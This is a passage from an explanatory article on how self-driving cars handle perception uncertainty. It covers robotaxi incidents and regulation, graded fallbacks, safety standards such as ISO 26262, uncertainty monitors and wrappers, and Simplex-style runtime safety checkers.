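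Smith considered other explanations for the jams. The power cut might have disrupted wireless links, the cars might have rejected everything the operators suggested, or the queue of requests might have been poorly managed, a weakness Smith had noticed across the industry. Waymo's account of a backlog fits poor queue management best, though it could also mean there were too few operators. If robotaxis are blocking one another, answering requests in the order they arrive can waste time, because a car at the back of a jam can't move even after it gets its answer. Software that treats each car separately can't determine which one to release first.

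Before the blackout, Smith and Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. The UN rules still have a gap in this area. In October 2026 the United Kingdom suggested that regulators might develop requirements for how a car must behave when expected remote support does not arrive. US federal policy is at an earlier stage. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on possible topics for voluntary guidance, including remote assistance.

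California has acted more quickly, though not always because of the blackout. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) dates the DMV's updated rules to 28 April 2026, but the DMV had published reasons for a draft a year earlier. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can order cars out of an area electronically, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The time limit does not apply to a car's own request for help. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive, according to the trucking site CDLLife. Limiting fleet size during a storm would address the queue directly.

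The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again, this time in holiday traffic. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling cars ran out of battery and blocked streets for hours, so even waiting in place is only a temporary fallback. The mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

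In November the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways after three of its cars failed to stop and entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The agency cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will stay until the company corrects the problem. These reports don't link the incursions to the update for dark signals, but a company in this position faces complaints both when its cars stop unnecessarily and when they fail to stop.

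### Matching the response to the doubt

Much of the difficulty comes from treating fallback as a choice between driving normally and stopping. With a graded response, the system adjusts its driving slightly when it is slightly unsure, and stops or asks for help only in serious cases.

Under Regulation No. 157, for example, the system selects a maximum operational speed according to the weather and the current capability of its sensors. Suppose a car can brake at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. If it can reliably detect an obstacle 60 metres away, it can drive at up to 92 km/h and still stop in time. If fog reduces that range to 30 metres, the limit falls to 64 km/h. The car can slow down without an alarm or a handover, but it needs an accurate estimate of its detection range, and a network may fail to recognise an obstacle without any sign that this range has shrunk.

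*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022), by Groß, Adler and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer IESE institute and Bosch, compares several ways to build graded responses into software. The researchers simulated one vehicle following another at 60 to 80 km/h. The gap the follower needs depends on how hard the leader can brake, which depends on the friction between the leader's tyres and the road. A cautious engineer would always assume the highest possible friction coefficient, 1.1. If a network can estimate the actual friction, the follower can drive closer on a wet road. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the leader could stop faster than the follower expects.

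Four patterns have been tested for handling uncertainty in a neural network's friction estimate. An uncertainty supervisor takes the estimate and the probability that it is too low, and replaces the estimate with the worst case if that probability exceeds a limit. A safety margin selector takes the whole distribution and picks the lowest friction value whose probability of being too low is within the limit. The other two patterns are adaptive versions of these, which change the limit with the situation.

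Suppose the network's friction estimate for a wet road has a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the chance that the true friction is higher than the value used must be no more than one in 100,000. If the network passes on only the value 0.8, that chance is about 7 in 10,000, so the supervisor rejects it and uses the worst-case value of 1.1. The margin selector uses 0.85 instead. At 20 m/s, this lets the follower drive 5.4 metres closer than the worst-case value would, while keeping the required level of safety.

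| How the software sets the friction value | Average gap, 0.1 s reaction time | Average gap, 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| One uncertainty estimate for all situations | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

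The best pattern shortened the gap by 4.3 metres, which is about 29% with the fast reaction time and 13% with the slow one. Most of the reduction comes from using the full distribution, and very little from adapting the limit. If the network's friction estimate is imprecise, the gap may not shrink at all. For example, with an estimated friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the required margin is as large as in the worst case.

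Groß and colleagues assumed a level of safety in this comparison rather than measuring it by counting crashes. When a driver was supervising, they allowed a probability of one in 100,000 that the friction value was too low. Otherwise they allowed one in a million. They then calculated the gaps. The simulation also used the network's exact error distribution, whereas real engineers would need about a million independent examples to support a one-in-a-million limit with conformal prediction. Groß and colleagues leave open how to handle errors that persist from one moment to the next or affect several components together. This kind of dependence overloaded the operators in the fleet example.

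Even so, the design has the advantage of falling back on a cautious number, so the vehicle keeps driving with a longer gap. But opening that gap takes time. If the estimate suddenly becomes useless and the follower has to drop back 4.3 metres, it needs over four seconds at a speed difference of 1 m/s. The simulation also covered only vehicles already travelling at the same speed.

### Keeping an escape path ready

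A planner can also prepare for doubt before it has to act. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, distinguish between reactive and proactive methods. A reactive planner follows its normal plan until it detects a problem, such as another car cutting in, and then switches to a fallback. A proactive planner prepares a plan for each possible outcome in advance. The plans share the same first stretch, because the car can't yet tell which outcome is coming, and they separate later. For two outcomes, a simplified version of the problem is

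$$\min\; p_1J_1+p_2J_2\quad\text{with}\quad u^{1}_k=u^{2}_k\ \text{ for } k<k_b$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, $J_i$ the cost of the plan for it, $u^i_k$ that plan's steering and braking at step $k$, and $k_b$ the step at which the plans separate. Both plans also have to be safe, however improbable their outcomes.

Suppose the car approaches the woman between the vans at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and can tell whether she is stepping out only when it is 12 metres away. A reactive planner keeps the car at that speed until then. If she steps out, the car would hit her at about 33 km/h, because it needs 19 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². A proactive planner has to leave enough room to stop, so it slows the car to 10.9 m/s (39 km/h) before the 12-metre point. If she stays where she is, the car speeds up again, having been delayed by about half a second.

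This makes the planner less dependent on exact probabilities. The car must be able to stop whether the chance of her stepping out is 10% or 40%. Zheng and colleagues give 0.95 as an example of a threshold at which software might treat an outcome as settled. Calibration matters again there, because an overconfident predictor would lead the planner to drop the escape path too early.

The number of plans can grow quickly. Ten people who might each step out or stay put create 1,024 combinations, so real planners have to leave most of them out. The method also covers only what Zheng and colleagues call "known unknowns", events whose general form engineers have anticipated. For scenes nobody anticipated, they find that researchers currently rely heavily on tests instead of formal guarantees.

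Contingency planning has an advantage with hidden people over a rule triggered by a detector's uncertainty. An occupancy grid marks the space behind a van as unseen, so the planner can prepare for someone there even if the detector has found no one.

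## What safety standards and certifiers accept

A carmaker can program a car to slow down when its neural network reports high uncertainty, without first proving that the estimate is reliable, as long as slowing down creates no new danger. It needs that proof only if it cites the slowdown as a reason the car is safe.

Those reasons make up the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the car at dusk, the main claim might be that it injures people less often than a human driver would. Claims about the detector, the brakes and the fallback support it, and each needs its own tests or analysis. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires every claim in a valid argument to have evidence based on factual, objective data (Kelly, 2026, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*).

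An integrity level is a measure of how much rigour a safety requirement needs. ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in vehicle electronics, has four levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D. Engineers look up the level in a table after rating how badly an accident could injure people, how often the situation occurs and how easily someone could prevent the harm. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics in industry, ties its levels to numerical limits. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) lists these limits and describes the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, an approved system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

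| IEC 61508 level | Failures per hour, continuous use | Failures per demand, occasional use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |

Safety credit is an assessor's recognition that a component reduces risk by a stated amount. Suppose a car's perception fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the assessor accepts that an uncertainty monitor catches 90% of those failures in time. The safety case can then use a rate of one in 100,000 hours. Without credit, the rate stays at one in 10,000 however well the monitor works, and other parts of the car have to make up the difference. The monitor's false alarms count against the car either way, so a team that expects no credit has little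 reason to install the monitor.

### The case against credit

The argument for refusing credit has four steps:

1. A safety function needs a demonstrated failure rate.
2. The uncertainty estimate comes from the same network and data as the output it judges.
3. The estimate and the output can therefore fail together.
4. No accepted test shows how often they do.

If all of this holds, the assessor has no number to put in the safety case. But each step overstates something that is true.

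### Demonstrating a failure rate

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$. The chance of driving $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, engineers need that chance to be at most 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T}\le 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T\ge\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For a rate of one failure in 100 million hours, this means about 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years to reach that total. One failure raises the requirement to about 474 million hours. A car that only just met the target rate would probably not pass, because it would average three failures in 300 million hours.

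ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software. It prescribes development methods instead, such as stricter test coverage at higher ASILs. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, explain that a software fault returns whenever the same input does, so engineers should fix it rather than count how often it occurs. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, list one failure in 100 million hours as the limit for ASIL D, but Werling and colleagues trace that figure to the requirements for hardware, whose parts break at random. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, write that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required in industry. Safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the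 rest.

Not every safety function therefore needs a demonstrated failure rate, but neural networks do not fit the exemption for software well. Shifting a pedestrian slightly within a picture can change a network's answer, and nobody can predict which shifts will do so. Aravantinos and Schlicht compare this to a random hardware failure. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to locate every pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most one metre. No current perception system always meets this requirement, so a rule that engineers must eliminate every known error cannot work, and some number has to describe the errors that remain.

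That number need not come from driving a finished car for centuries. Werling and colleagues work through an example with illustrative figures, in which a vehicle sticks out into the car's lane. The rate of serious injuries is

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}}=\lambda_s\,p_b\,p_c\,p_i$$

where $\lambda_s$ is how often the situation arises (once in 50 hours), $p_b$ the probability that the car fails to react, $p_c$ the probability that this causes a crash (1) and $p_i$ the probability that the crash causes a serious injury (0.1). If the acceptable rate is one injury in a billion hours, $p_b$ can be at most 5 in 10 million. Demonstrating that for the car as a whole would take about two million encounters without a failure.

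Their example design has three separate sensor channels (camera, radar and lidar) and brakes if at least two detect the obstacle. If each channel misses it with a small probability $p$, independently of the others, the vote fails with a probability of about $3p^2$. Each channel then needs a $p$ of about 1 in 2,450. Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probability as $(f+1)/(n+2)$ after $f$ failures in $n$ trials. By that formula, about 2,450 staged encounters without a miss would be enough.

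### When failures have a shared cause

This saving depends on the channels missing obstacles independently. Suppose each channel misses 0.2% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the vote fails about 12 times in a million encounters. Now suppose half of each channel's misses happen in the 1% of encounters with heavy spray. Each channel then misses 10% of obstacles in spray, and the vote fails about 283 times in a million, even though each channel's overall miss rate is still 0.2%.

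Such causes are common. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar both sometimes struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. Safety engineers still use redundancy, but they model the dependence between channels and try to reduce it. In the BMW paper's example, engineers train the three channels on independent sets of data.

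An uncertainty estimate usually relies on the same image, internal features and training data as the output it applies to, so the two are less independent than a radar and a camera. That is a good reason to give the estimate less credit than a separate sensor, but how much credit it should get depends on how many of the network's errors it catches.

In 2020, Aravantinos and Schlicht, who worked at Autonomous Intelligent Driving and Volkswagen, proposed measuring the share of perception failures that an uncertainty threshold detects. They compare the threshold to the self-tests that detect hardware faults. In ISO 26262, the share of faults that such a test detects is its diagnostic coverage, and Annex D of the standard's hardware part grades 60% as low, 90% as medium and 99% as high. If perception fails at a rate $\lambda$ and the threshold's coverage is $c$, undetected failures occur at a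 rate of $\lambda(1-c)$.

Aravantinos and Schlicht propose that engineers first list the faults that matter, such as "pedestrian mistaken for a car" or a heading that is wrong by more than a set angle. The engineers then choose an uncertainty threshold and count how many of these faults it catches on a test set. They don't have to decide what an uncertainty of 0.3 means, or rely on the spread of results across repeated dropout runs, which Aravantinos and Schlicht say offers no guarantee because the network itself produces the samples.

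Grewal and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks in a driving simulator, and it caught 84% of failures three seconds ahead. By this measure, it would rank between low and medium. Treating a fault as yes-or-no also loses information. Werling and colleagues keep detection distance as a continuous quantity, because a late detection can still make a crash much less severe.

To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99%, engineers need a sample of 299 independent faults, all of them detected. If the network fails once in 10,000 hours, collecting that many faults takes about 3 million hours of ordinary driving. Directly demonstrating the resulting rate of one undetected failure in a million hours would take just as long. Measuring coverage therefore saves driving only if engineers can produce faults on purpose, for example on a test track or in a simulator.

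The faults engineers produce for a test will mostly be of kinds they already know. Suppose these kinds make up 80% of the network's real failures, and the uncertainty estimate detects 95% of them. The other 20% come from unnoticed gaps in the training data, and the estimate detects only 10% of those. A test on the known kinds gives a coverage of 95%, but the true figure is 78%, so more than four times as many failures go undetected as the test result would imply. A monitor with no connection to the network has the same problem if engineers tune it only on known failures.

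### What the main documents require

Most of the documents that assessors consult are voluntary standards, which become binding only through a law, a contract or a company's own commitment.

| Document | Edition | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, faults in vehicle electronics | Second, 2018 | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448, hazards without a fault | First, 2022 | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | First, 2024 | Publicly available specification, a step short of a full standard |
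| UL 4600, autonomous products | Third, 2023 | Voluntary standard |
| IEC 61508, industrial safety electronics | Second, 2010 | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, AI and functional safety | First, 2024 | Technical report without requirements |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning | Issue 2, 2024 | Guidance |

ISO 26262 covers deviations from a specification and assumes that the specification itself is safe. Werling and colleagues point out that driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction if nobody specified that the car must slow for potholes. Likewise, a detector's uncertainty about the woman between the vans is not a malfunction unless the specification makes it one. The standard does not require networks to report uncertainty, but it allows for a monitor. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a separate monitor can count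 as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, with its own diagnostic coverage. This is a proposal from researchers, not a certifier's decision.

ISO 26262 also limits how far adding a monitor could lower the safety level required of other components. Under Part 9, clause 5.4.4, engineers may split one ASIL D requirement between two ASIL B elements only if each element meets the original requirement by itself. An imperfect sensor channel cannot do that, so according to Werling and colleagues each channel keeps its original level, even when combining the channels' outputs by vote is far more reliable than using any single channel. An uncertainty monitor that misses some failures would probably face the same obstacle.

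The other rule concerns monitors that tolerate more uncertainty in some situations than in others. Groß and colleagues, who compared ways to act on a network's friction estimate, cite Part 3, clause 6.4.2.7, which forbids engineers from dividing situations so finely that the integrity level drops inappropriately. Without this rule, engineers could split "pedestrian at night" into many rare cases, each of which would seem to need little protection.

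ISO 21448 fits the dusk scene better because it covers hazards that arise without a fault in the system. Abrecht and colleagues describe the standard's chain of causes, in which a triggering condition, such as poor light, exposes a weakness in the network, the network's output is wrong or incomplete, and the car may then behave dangerously. Clause 11 requires manufacturers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in the field. A manufacturer can meet both requirements by studying reports from its fleet, without building a car that reacts to uncertainty while driving.

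ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to machine learning. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that the new document covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the ordinary electronics. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a recommendation to derive AI safety requirements partly from weaknesses that engineers find during operation. The development cycle also includes runtime monitoring of the AI's behaviour and performance, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025).

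This supports uncertainty monitoring in principle but does not settle how much credit a monitor should get. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the network. ISO 21448 recommends doing this for highly automated cars but is vague about how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends the same methods at every integrity level.

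IEC 61508 is more restrictive. A table in its software part marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 and above. The entry predates modern neural networks and concerns AI that corrects faults, so it does not clearly cover a network that only outputs an uncertainty estimate. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can be applied to the first, additional methods might make the second acceptable, and no known methods suffice for the third. ISO and IEC then began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

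UL 4600 requires a safety case but does not prescribe a design. A manufacturer may therefore argue that an uncertainty estimate reduces risk, but it must find the evidence itself.

EASA comes closest to asking for uncertainty estimates, in its concept paper. The agency expects developers to monitor whether a network's inputs are within its intended operating conditions, and to give users an indication of confidence in its outputs. This indication helps explain the system to users, which is different from crediting the indication with a failure rate. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

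BMW's approval shows that regulators can accept a statistical argument about imperfect perception, in which engineers estimated before release how often perception would fail in each type of dangerous situation. Assessors are less familiar with uncertainty estimates that change with every frame. Groß and colleagues note that engineers who follow traditional safety standards calculate failure probabilities during design and seldom estimate them in operation.

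### Fraunhofer's uncertainty wrapper

Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute IESE have developed an estimate meant for this kind of scrutiny, which they call an uncertainty wrapper. It treats the network as a black box and estimates from outside how likely its answer is to be wrong. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested it on a network that recognises traffic signs. It works as follows:

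1. Engineers list conditions that affect the network and that the car could measure, such as rain, darkness, a dirty lens or motion blur.
2. A decision tree learns to divide images by these conditions. It might ask whether it is dark and then whether the lens is dirty, until each final group, or leaf, contains images with a similar risk of error.
3. Engineers run the network on separate calibration images and count its errors in each leaf. From the count they calculate an upper limit for the true error rate, at a confidence of 99.9%. Each leaf must contain at least 200 calibration images.
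4. In operation, the wrapper finds the leaf that matches the current conditions and outputs its limit.

A full wrapper also checks whether the car is outside the area the network was built for, for example by using GPS. The test did not include this check.

An assessor can read the tree and check the count in every leaf, which is impossible with a number from inside a network. The limit also includes a penalty for scarce data. If a leaf has $n$ independent calibration images and no errors, the standard calculation gives

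$$u=1-0.001^{1/n}$$

With 200 images, the limit is 3.4% even though the network made no mistakes. Lowering it to 0.72% would take about 960 images without an error, and lowering it to one in a million would take almost 7 million.

The lowest limit in any leaf was 0.72%, and it applied to 65.9% of the test cases. The wrapper achieved this by combining up to ten successive images of the same sign. A majority vote over the images cut the network's error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%, and the tree could also use information such as how often the earlier answers had agreed.

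Groß and colleagues also tried the simpler method of multiplying the uncertainties of successive images. If three images each have a 5% chance of error, multiplying gives a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three are wrong. But if dirt on the lens caused the first error, it will probably cause the next two as well, so the real chance stays near 5%. In the test, multiplication made the estimates clearly overconfident.

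The wrapper's own limits are also less reliable because the calibration images were not independent, as a confidence of 99.9% assumes. The researchers started with only 392 recorded approaches to a sign and copied each under 28 simulated settings. The limits did hold on a separate test set, but the researchers had built it in the same way. Slightly heavier rain can also move an image into another leaf of the decision tree and change the estimate abruptly, a weakness that *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses.

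The wrapper partly answers the objection that an uncertainty estimate comes from the same network whose errors it should predict. It can get information about rain and dirt from other sensors, so it can report high uncertainty even when the network's confidence is high. But it accounts only for conditions the engineers listed. If the network fails on signs with an unusual typeface and the engineers didn't list typefaces, the wrapper averages those errors with the other results in a leaf, which hides them. Even its best limit allows one misread sign in 139, so it could support only modest credit.

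### Placing uncertainty in a safety argument

Czarnecki and Salay listed seven sources of perceptual uncertainty, from vague definitions of "pedestrian" to badly aligned sensors, but left the structure of the safety argument to later work. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from methods assessors already know. It uses hazard analysis and fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes) to find the conditions that matter for safety. A probabilistic model then combines these conditions with the uncertainty from the data and the network, and updates the result as conditions change. The paper's example is object detection in an automated parking system.

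Herd and colleagues, at another Fraunhofer institute, keep a separate record of evidence for each situation and update it with data from the field. The network can run in shadow mode, in which engineers record its outputs but the car ignores them. The uncertainty about each situation follows the same formula as in an evidential network with two classes, except that the evidence is a count of test results. After $r$ correct outputs and $s$ failures, uncertainty is $2/(r+s+2)$ and belief in the network is $r/(r+s+2)$. This uncertainty reflects a lack of test evidence rather than the uncertainty in the network's output for one image. After 98 correct outputs and no failures on dry days, belief is 0.98 and uncertainty is 0.02. After two correct outputs and no failures on snowy nights, both are 0.5. The success rate is 100% in both cases, so it would not show that the network has barely been tested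 on snowy nights. The method assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation, and someone still has to determine which outputs were correct.

All such methods depend on assumptions that engineers should be able to check. In their survey, Li and colleagues distinguish a guarantee about a model from one about the real machine. A guarantee about the model applies to the machine only if its assumptions hold there. They found 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. More than half of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned modelling, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception, although safety was the most common guarantee.

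One paper's guarantee assumes that no more than a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length. A car can check this while driving, but it has no comparable way to confirm conformal prediction's assumption that new data resemble the calibration data. An assessor can therefore reasonably treat the two guarantees differently, even if the mathematics is equally sound.

### Evidence after retraining or an update

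Test results apply to the version of the software that was tested. After an ordinary software change, engineers can often identify the affected lines and argue that the rest behaves as before. That argument is hard to make after retraining, which can change millions of parameters at once. A company that updated its network every month would need more than 400,000 cars driving non-stop to collect 300 million hours of driving before the next version.

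Recorded tests make this more manageable. In staged experiments, Werling and colleagues save the sensor data and the true positions of objects, then run every new software version on the recordings. This shows whether a retrained network still detects an obstacle at the same distance. It can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had braked earlier, and recordings from old sensors are not enough to predict how new ones will perform.

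The uncertainty estimate needs its own tests after each update, even if the network has become more accurate. A threshold that caught 90% of errors in the old version may catch 70% in the new one, because retraining can change both the errors and the scores. With an uncertainty wrapper, engineers can run the calibration images again and recalculate the limit for each leaf. But if they try 20 networks on the same images and keep the one with the best limit, that limit may look good partly by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 limits for a given leaf is too low can reach 2%, instead of the 0.1% stated for a single limit.

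In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a process for managing software updates and to assess whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, they may need an extension of the approval. Changing the level of uncertainty at which a car brakes could require such an extension. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so no federal agency approves such a change in advance.

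Field monitoring can reveal problems that the tests missed. Werling and colleagues give the example of a team that analyses every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock, and shuts the system down on a stretch of road where unexplained cases cluster. Such monitoring would quickly expose an update that made cars stop too often. But if an update made the network wrongly confident, the cars would stop less often, and the team might not notice the problem until a crash.

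## Safety checks that do not rely on the network's own estimate

Another approach is to have a separate, simpler system check what the network does, without using the network's uncertainty estimates. One attraction is that engineers have to test those estimates again after retraining the network, while a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever is ahead works the same way as before.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee of safety, one that holds every time its conditions are met. A simple checker can give such a guarantee, and it can also stop the car when the network is wrong but reports high confidence, which an uncertainty monitor cannot do. Uber had switched off a separate check of this general kind, Volvo's emergency braking, in its Tempe test car.

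### A simple controller behind an advanced one

The best-known design is called Simplex. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois and a co-author of the 2026 paper, described it in 2001. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify. A typical cycle works like this:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
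2. The software predicts where that action would leave the machine at the end of the cycle.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

The guarantee depends on a set of recoverable states. From every state in the set, the simple controller has at least one safe action that leads to another state in the set, so a machine that starts inside the set and follows the rule never leaves it.

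Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$ towards a parked lorry at distance $d$, and the simple controller brakes at rate $a$. With a cycle of length $\Delta t$, the car may hold its speed for another cycle only if

$$d-v\,\Delta t\ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 14 m/s (50 km/h), with braking at 6 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the simple controller has to take over when the car is 17.7 metres from the lorry. If it waited until the car was 10 metres away, the car would hit the lorry at about 31 km/h.

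The rule works however the advanced controller chose its action, so that controller can be a neural network of any size. But the rule needs an accurate measurement of $d$. If the car takes $d$ from a detector that has missed the lorry, the road looks empty and the simple controller never takes over.

### Finding obstacles without a neural network

Perception Simplex, which Bansal and others published in 2024, addresses this problem. Its safety layer uses an ordinary geometric algorithm to group neighbouring laser points into objects. It does not try to work out what the objects are. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

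$$y\ge kx+b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. The car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain, so this formula also sets a top speed. The table assumes, for illustration, that $k$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.1 metres, and that the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds.

| Height of obstacle | Certain detection up to | Top speed |
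|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 60 m | 92 km/h |
| 0.3 m | 20 m | 52 km/h |
| 0.15 m | 5 m | 24 km/h |

Someone therefore has to decide how small an obstacle the guarantee should cover. The scanner's speed matters too. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, it scanned only twice a second, and waiting half a second for the next scan would lower the middle figure from 52 to 43 km/h.

When the safety layer finds a dangerous obstacle that the network has missed, its only response is to brake to a full stop, which can create a new danger. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unknown whether a safety check stopped either car.

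The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move. Bansal and colleagues point out that it still holds if obstacles move away from the car, so it can apply on motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. The guarantee does not cover the woman between the vans, who could step out when the car is already too close to stop.

### Letting the checker use the network's lanes

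Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake for an obstacle beside the car's path. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer takes lane boundaries from the neural network. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away. The safety layer can also send the location of a missed obstacle to the network's planner, which then gets one chance to propose a safe path before the brakes come on.

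Bansal and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to test the lane information with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each scene, in clear daylight and without traffic.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
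|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both checkers prevented every collision, but Perception Simplex failed to finish nine of ten drives past an obstacle that the car passed safely every time with the network alone. Adding lane information reduced the failures to three, though the completed drives still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone. A conservative checker can cause as much needless braking as a badly tuned uncertainty threshold.

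TransFuser++ cannot take instructions about obstacles, so the researchers tested the link to the planner separately, in nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 drives with an obstacle in its lane. They report no nuPlan result without the link, so it is hard to tell how much the link helped.

Bansal and colleagues let a safety checker use some outputs of the network it checks, but none that feed the obstacle detector, because an error in one of those could disable both the detector and its checker. The checker may use lane detection, which neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. They prove that if the lanes are detected correctly and the other assumptions hold, a missed obstacle alone cannot cause a collision.

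The proof does not cover a frame in which the network gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong. Let $f_1$ be the chance that wrong lanes lead to an unsafe action by themselves, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does so when there is no checker, and $f_3$ the chance that wrong lanes mislead the checker. When both errors occur, the chance of an unsafe action is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{network alone:}\quad & f_1+f_2-f_1f_2\\
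\text{Perception Simplex:}\quad & f_1\\
\text{Synergistic Simplex:}\quad & f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3
\end{aligned}$$

With values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the results are 0.92, 0.20 and 0.56. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but in this example using the lanes nearly triples the risk, from 0.20 to 0.56.

How much this matters depends on how often the two errors occur together. In TransFuser++, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and laser data. The paper counts them as independent because neither is an input to the other, but glare could spoil both in the same frame. The paper also says that using the lanes adds no new failure modes, which is doubtful. If the network misses a parked lorry and puts the lane boundary on the wrong side of it, Perception Simplex brakes, while Synergistic Simplex may only release the throttle.

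### Rules, plausibility and sensor health

Other checks compare the car's situation with fixed limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) defines a safe state by a minimum distance to other objects, a minimum time to collision and a minimum margin to the edge of the road. Time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed. The distance and time limits each catch dangers that the other misses. A car following 10 metres behind a lorry at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, but it could not stop in time if the lorry braked hard. A car doing 30 m/s towards a wall 40 metres away has plenty of distance but only 1.3 seconds before impact.

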